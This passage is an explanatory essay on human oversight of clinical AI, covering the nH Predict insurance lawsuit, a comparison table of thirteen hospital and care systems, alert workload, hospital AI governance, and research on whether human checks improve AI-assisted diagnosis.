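A lawsuit in Minnesota concerns a similar promise in an insurance contract. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, which are private versions of Medicare, the US health programme mainly for older people. Its subsidiary naviHealth manages patients' stays in skilled nursing facilities, where many people recover after leaving hospital. The nH Predict algorithm estimates how long a patient will need to stay, based on similar past patients. The estate of Gene Lokken and other plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the algorithm in place of physicians to refuse payment for care.

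The complaint also alleges that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the algorithm's estimates of how long patients would stay. STAT, a health news outlet, reported in November 2023 that managers wanted employees to keep stays within 1% of the projected length. If the allegation is true, a nurse who thought a patient needed another week had the authority to approve it but risked being disciplined or dismissed for doing so.

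UnitedHealth denies that the algorithm refuses anyone care. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, can approve a stay, but only physicians can refuse one. naviHealth has about 122 physicians, and the company says they review each patient's information individually without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use its estimates to prepare for a patient's discharge, for instance by arranging care at home.

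Even on this account, the algorithm may affect patients. Coordinators also use its estimates to help set the date of the next review, although the company says the schedule depends on the coordinators' clinical judgement. At each review, a coordinator either authorises a longer stay or refers the case to a physician. A short estimate could therefore lead to an earlier review and an earlier refusal, even if the physician never looked at the estimate.

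In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The contract claims survived because UnitedHealth's own documents had said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, requires UnitedHealth to give the plaintiffs evidence about the alleged pressure, including records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and physicians who make recommendations about these stays. The company must also produce documents about its internal AI Review Board's oversight of nH Predict, but not the source code.

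The order cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after hospital more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase warrants scrutiny, but naviHealth also brought new staff and procedures, so the figure doesn't show how much of the increase the algorithm caused. Posts that spread in September 2026 claimed the AI had a 90% error rate, and Potter (2026) pointed out in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that the case was nearly three years old. The 90% in the complaint refers to refusals that patients appealed. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the share of all refusals that were wrong could be much lower.

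The case has not reached trial. On 1 September 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts. The court had not then ruled on whether nH Predict made coverage decisions.

### Five questions across thirteen cases

The table answers the five accountability questions for nH Predict and 12 other systems. For a robot, the output is whatever the robot does.

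| Case | Who sees the output? | Who can check it against the person? | Who may act against it? | Who explains the result? | Who bears the consequences? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert, Henderson | Charge nurse | Hart | Hart, by refusing; a physician, by ordering something else | Hart | The patient; Hart, at work |
| Sepsis Watch, Duke | Rapid response nurse | Emergency physician | Emergency physician | The nurse by phone, then the physician | The patient; the nurse, if she delays a call |
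| Monitoring alerts, Modesto | Monitoring team and bedside nurse | Bedside nurse | Bedside nurse, but only after checking | Bedside nurse | The patient; the nurse, if she skips a check |
| BioButton, Davis | Nurses | Nurses | Nurses, for each alert; the hospital, by dropping the sensor | Nurses | The patient |
| Bed and motion sensors, China | Caregivers; some families, through the log | Caregivers | Caregivers, more easily if experienced | Caregiver on duty | The resident; the caregiver who changed a setting |
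| Hug, Sakura | Care worker and resident | Care worker | Care workers, by not using it; the director, by returning it | Care workers and director | Residents and care workers |
| Välkky, Helsinki | Operator and patient | Operator, through cameras; any nurse beside the robot | Operator | Operator, or the nurse beside the robot | The patient |
| Fracture AI, Denmark | Treating doctor | Treating doctor | Treating doctor, often with a specialist | Treating doctor | The patient; the doctor, if she dismisses a correct mark |
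| AI first reader, Danish breast screening | Screening staff | Second reader, from the images | Not the second reader alone | The screening programme, if anyone | The woman screened |
| Heart prognosis, Denmark | Cardiologist | Cardiologist | Cardiologist | Cardiologist, if the patient hears of it | The patient |
| Sofiya, New York | Patient | Nurses, after the call | Nurses, after the call | Nurses | The patient |
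| Prescription renewals, Utah | Patient | Nobody, if the renewal is fully automatic | A doctor, if the patient reaches one | Doctronic | The patient; possibly Doctronic |
| nH Predict | Coordinators, nursing homes and families | Coordinators and nursing-home staff | Coordinators, by approving a longer stay; physicians, by deciding not to refuse it | The nursing home gives notice; details follow only an appeal | The patient; allegedly, staff who depart from the estimate |

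The cardiologist and the emergency doctor are in the best position to oversee an AI because each sees the output, can examine the patient, makes the decision and can explain it. At Duke, the nurse who sees the warning has to persuade a physician who can examine the patient. In Danish breast screening, the second reader can examine the same images as the AI but cannot overrule it alone. Under Medicare's rules, a nursing home must tell a patient that her cover is ending even when the insurer made that decision. She receives a detailed explanation only if she appeals, so she has to decide whether to appeal before she has the full reasons.

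Patients and residents bear consequences in every case, often along with the nurse or care worker nearest to them. The people who chose the system, set its threshold or tied a protocol to it rarely appear in the table. The director of Wright's care home is an exception, because he watched the trials and could send the robots back. But researchers or journalists took an interest in many of these cases because they were unusual or something had gone wrong, so the cases cannot show how common this pattern is.

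### Forty alerts in one shift

Someone who has the access and authority to check an AI still needs time to do it. In an invented example, a nurse receives 40 alerts in a 12-hour shift. If she spends ten minutes on each, they take 400 minutes, or 56% of the shift. That leaves 320 minutes, or 64 for each of her five patients, to cover medicines, washing, conversation, records and her own breaks. If only one alert in five is correct, as at Duke, she spends 320 of the 400 minutes on false alarms.

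A nurse could review 40 alerts in 80 minutes by spending two minutes on each. Two minutes is enough time to read a screen, but often not to examine a patient. The hospital's log would still list every alert as reviewed.

A hospital could instead start with how much time a nurse has for alerts. If she gets 40 and each takes ten minutes to check properly, she can check 12 in two hours. The hospital can raise the threshold until she gets no more than 12, which means missing more sick patients, or pay somebody else to check the other 28. Those would take 280 minutes, well over a third of a colleague's shift. Even 12 alerts could be too many if several arrive together. With three at once, the third patient waits 20 minutes before the nurse starts checking on her.

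### Who checks the system itself?

A nurse who checks alerts one at a time can't easily tell whether the system has become less accurate since last year. Someone has to compare its results across many patients, and in radiology that person is often a volunteer. For *The ‘Wild West’ of Medicine*, Ganesh, Schiff and Anderson (2025) interviewed 22 people in the United States and Britain between March 2024 and March 2025. Most were radiologists, medical physicists or other radiation specialists, and most had helped to govern AI in a hospital or professional society. The sample also included two people from industry and a former regulator.

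They agreed almost unanimously that the clinician who uses an AI is ultimately responsible for what happens to the patient. They were much less sure who should keep testing the AI. One British clinical scientist said there was little point in planning the work "until someone agrees whose responsibility it is". Some thought each department should do it, and others preferred the NHS or an independent body. A radiologist at an American hospital with few resources relied on suppliers to report how well their own products worked.

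Setting up AI committees was in some people's job descriptions, but others did it unpaid. Hospitals also used medical students and residents, who eventually move on. A British scientist said that colleagues did the work because it was right, "not because there's money attached". This goodwill is a poor basis for a safety check that has to continue for as long as the AI is in use.

Some committees could block a purchase, while others mostly asked for better paperwork, partly because they feared that colleagues would find a way around a firm refusal. Approval took so much effort that checking the tools afterwards could become "an afterthought", as one participant put it. A radiologist at a US academic centre said they had five AI tools and didn't really track the quality of any of them. A radiologist in Britain who had already introduced AI tools believed that a CE mark, which a product needs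 for sale in Europe, meant that a tool would work on the hospital's own patients.

In one case from the interviews, oversight created more work without settling who had authority. An AI flagged bleeding in a patient's brain, but a radiologist reviewed the scan and found none. The treating physician, who had also seen the AI's result, insisted that the radiologist phone a specialist at another centre in the middle of the night. An extra opinion may be justified when the risk is so serious, but the hospital had apparently not decided which reading should prevail when the radiologist and the AI disagreed.

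Ganesh and colleagues recruited many participants through professional contacts, conferences and recommendations, and all but one of the American participants were from academic medical centres. Smaller hospitals probably have less oversight than these interviews suggest. *Sociotechnical Misalignments in Hospital AI System Implementation* (2026) is a hospital case study of "sociotechnical misalignment", researchers' term for a poor fit between a technology and the organisation around it.

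Hospitals could share some of the work. Several participants wanted a neutral place to publish results on how AI products perform, but fear of lawsuits and reputational damage discouraged hospitals from contributing. The Danish journal Tidsskrift for Forskning i Sygdom og Samfund describes two forums in Norway that have tried to develop knowledge about health AI collectively. Even with a shared database, hospitals would still need to test locally, because an AI can perform differently on different groups of patients.

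### Can a human check protect a bad system?

Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, thinks that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022), he surveys about 40 such policies and argues that people are generally unable to do what the policies expect, since they often fail to recognise when an algorithm is wrong. The requirement then makes a flawed tool easier to adopt, because an agency can answer any criticism by saying that a person makes the final decision. The supplier and managers avoid hard questions about the tool, and the overseer can be blamed if something goes wrong.

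A commercial algorithm helped American health systems choose patients for extra care. It used each patient's predicted cost as a measure of how ill they were. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the algorithm rated Black patients as less ill. A doctor looking at one patient's score would have had little chance of noticing this. Ziad Obermeyer and his colleagues found it by comparing the records of many patients.

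Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review and approve the plan.

Human oversight may often fail because people work in bad conditions, and better conditions might improve it. Green himself said that reviewers on online platforms are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases, as Hindi (2025) reports in *Green*. Article 26 of the AI Act requires competence, authority and support for the people who oversee AI. But *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the Act focuses on suppliers and neglects how design and context cause people to over-rely on AI. For example, a supplier can warn a nurse about automation bias in the instructions, but the warning doesn't reduce the 40 alerts she has to handle.

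Another reply is that medicine differs from much of the government work Green had in mind. An official reviewing a benefit claim often has only the file the algorithm used, whereas Hart could see his patient's catheter and the Danish surgeon could find an old scar on a sore thumb. This is a good defence of oversight by someone who meets the patient, but a weaker one of oversight by Duke's nurses, who read much the same record as the software, or by an insurer's physician who reviews documents.

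Green's alternative also depends on people with time and skill. If a hospital's AI committee consists of volunteers, moving responsibility from the bedside to the committee may only overwork the volunteers instead of the bedside staff. Still, Green is right that a hospital that relies on nurses to catch an AI's errors should have evidence that they catch them, just as it would want evidence that the AI works.

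### When a human check makes results worse

A harder objection is that a doctor may introduce more errors than she removes. In an invented example, an AI gives the right diagnosis in 95 of 100 cases. A doctor reviews them all and changes ten. She corrects three of the AI's five mistakes but replaces seven right answers with wrong ones. The final diagnosis is then right in 91 cases, four fewer than if she had changed nothing.

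*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a 2024 randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, tested 50 American physicians on written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those with only their usual references had 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it. But in a 2025 study by many of the same researchers, in which 92 physicians had to decide how to manage patients, those with GPT-4 did better than those without it, and about as well as GPT-4 alone.

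*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone and also from 2024, pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. Models more capable than GPT-4, which dates from 2023, could therefore make the problem worse.

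These experiments did not test whole hospitals. In the diagnostic trial, someone had already examined the patient, asked the right questions and written down the answers. An AI on a ward may lack that information, as the Danish heart algorithm did when it put Peter in the best prognosis class without any record of his cardiac arrests. The result also depends on how people use the AI. In Liu and Wu's experiment, a well-timed prompt about responsibility seemed to help.

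So a human check does not always make a diagnosis more accurate. Where good trials show that an AI does better alone on a task, a hospital should not ask a doctor to second-guess every result just to reassure patients. It could let her override the AI only when she has information the AI lacked, such as a symptom missing from the record. In the invented example, this rule would help if it prevented most of the seven harmful changes without losing the three good ones, which a hospital would have to test.

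Other reasons for oversight do not depend on the doctor being more accurate than the AI. Someone has to notice when a scanner sends the wrong type of image or a model's accuracy falls, which calls for regular testing of the whole system more than a second look at each patient. Patients also have to make choices that no accuracy score can settle, such as whether a few more months of life are worth a harsh treatment. A patient who thinks the AI is wrong needs to reach someone who will listen and can change the decision. Patients in Utah may struggle to do this when a chatbot renews a prescription.

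Accountability also remains, but it may shift to the managers who let the AI work alone, as in Danish breast screening. A doctor who signs 200 results that she has no time to examine adds little more than her name to the record.

### What an overseer needs

Besides the AI's score, a person who checks individual outputs needs to know which data the system used, what it cannot detect, and how often its warnings are right for patients like hers. The cardiologist Hans could dismiss Peter's prognosis because he knew what the algorithm was missing. A hospital cannot give her all of this information if it has never measured the system's errors on its own patients.

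Whoever checks the AI's alerts needs enough time to do it properly, and the hospital should work out how much before the launch. It can time a sample of proper checks, multiply the average by the expected number of alerts per shift, add the time needed for work delayed by the checks, and see whether the total fits into a shift.

A doctor's skill also needs testing, because practice with an AI may weaken her ability to work without it. A hospital could give staff 100 old cases, with deliberate errors in ten of the AI's outputs, and count how many errors they catch. It should also count how many correct outputs they reject, since a doctor who rejects everything would catch all ten errors. If staff catch only two, more warnings about automation bias are unlikely to be enough, and the hospital may need to change how the system presents its results, for instance by asking the doctor for her own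 judgement first.

A nurse's authority to override an alert has to cover what happens after she refuses to follow it. Hart could refuse to give fluids, but he could not order the treatment his patient still needed. Nurses should have a doctor they can reach within minutes, and a way to get a faulty system switched off or its threshold changed.

Finally, a nurse needs protection when she overrides the AI in good faith and is wrong. Hospitals should judge her decision by what she could have known at the time, and they should review a sample of cases where staff agreed with the AI as well as cases where they didn't. If managers examine only overrides, staff will learn that agreeing is safer. The same applies to pay and appraisal. A rule that lets a nurse depart from an estimate gives patients little protection if her manager counts how often she does it, which is why the records of naviHealth's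 employees matter so much in the Minnesota case.
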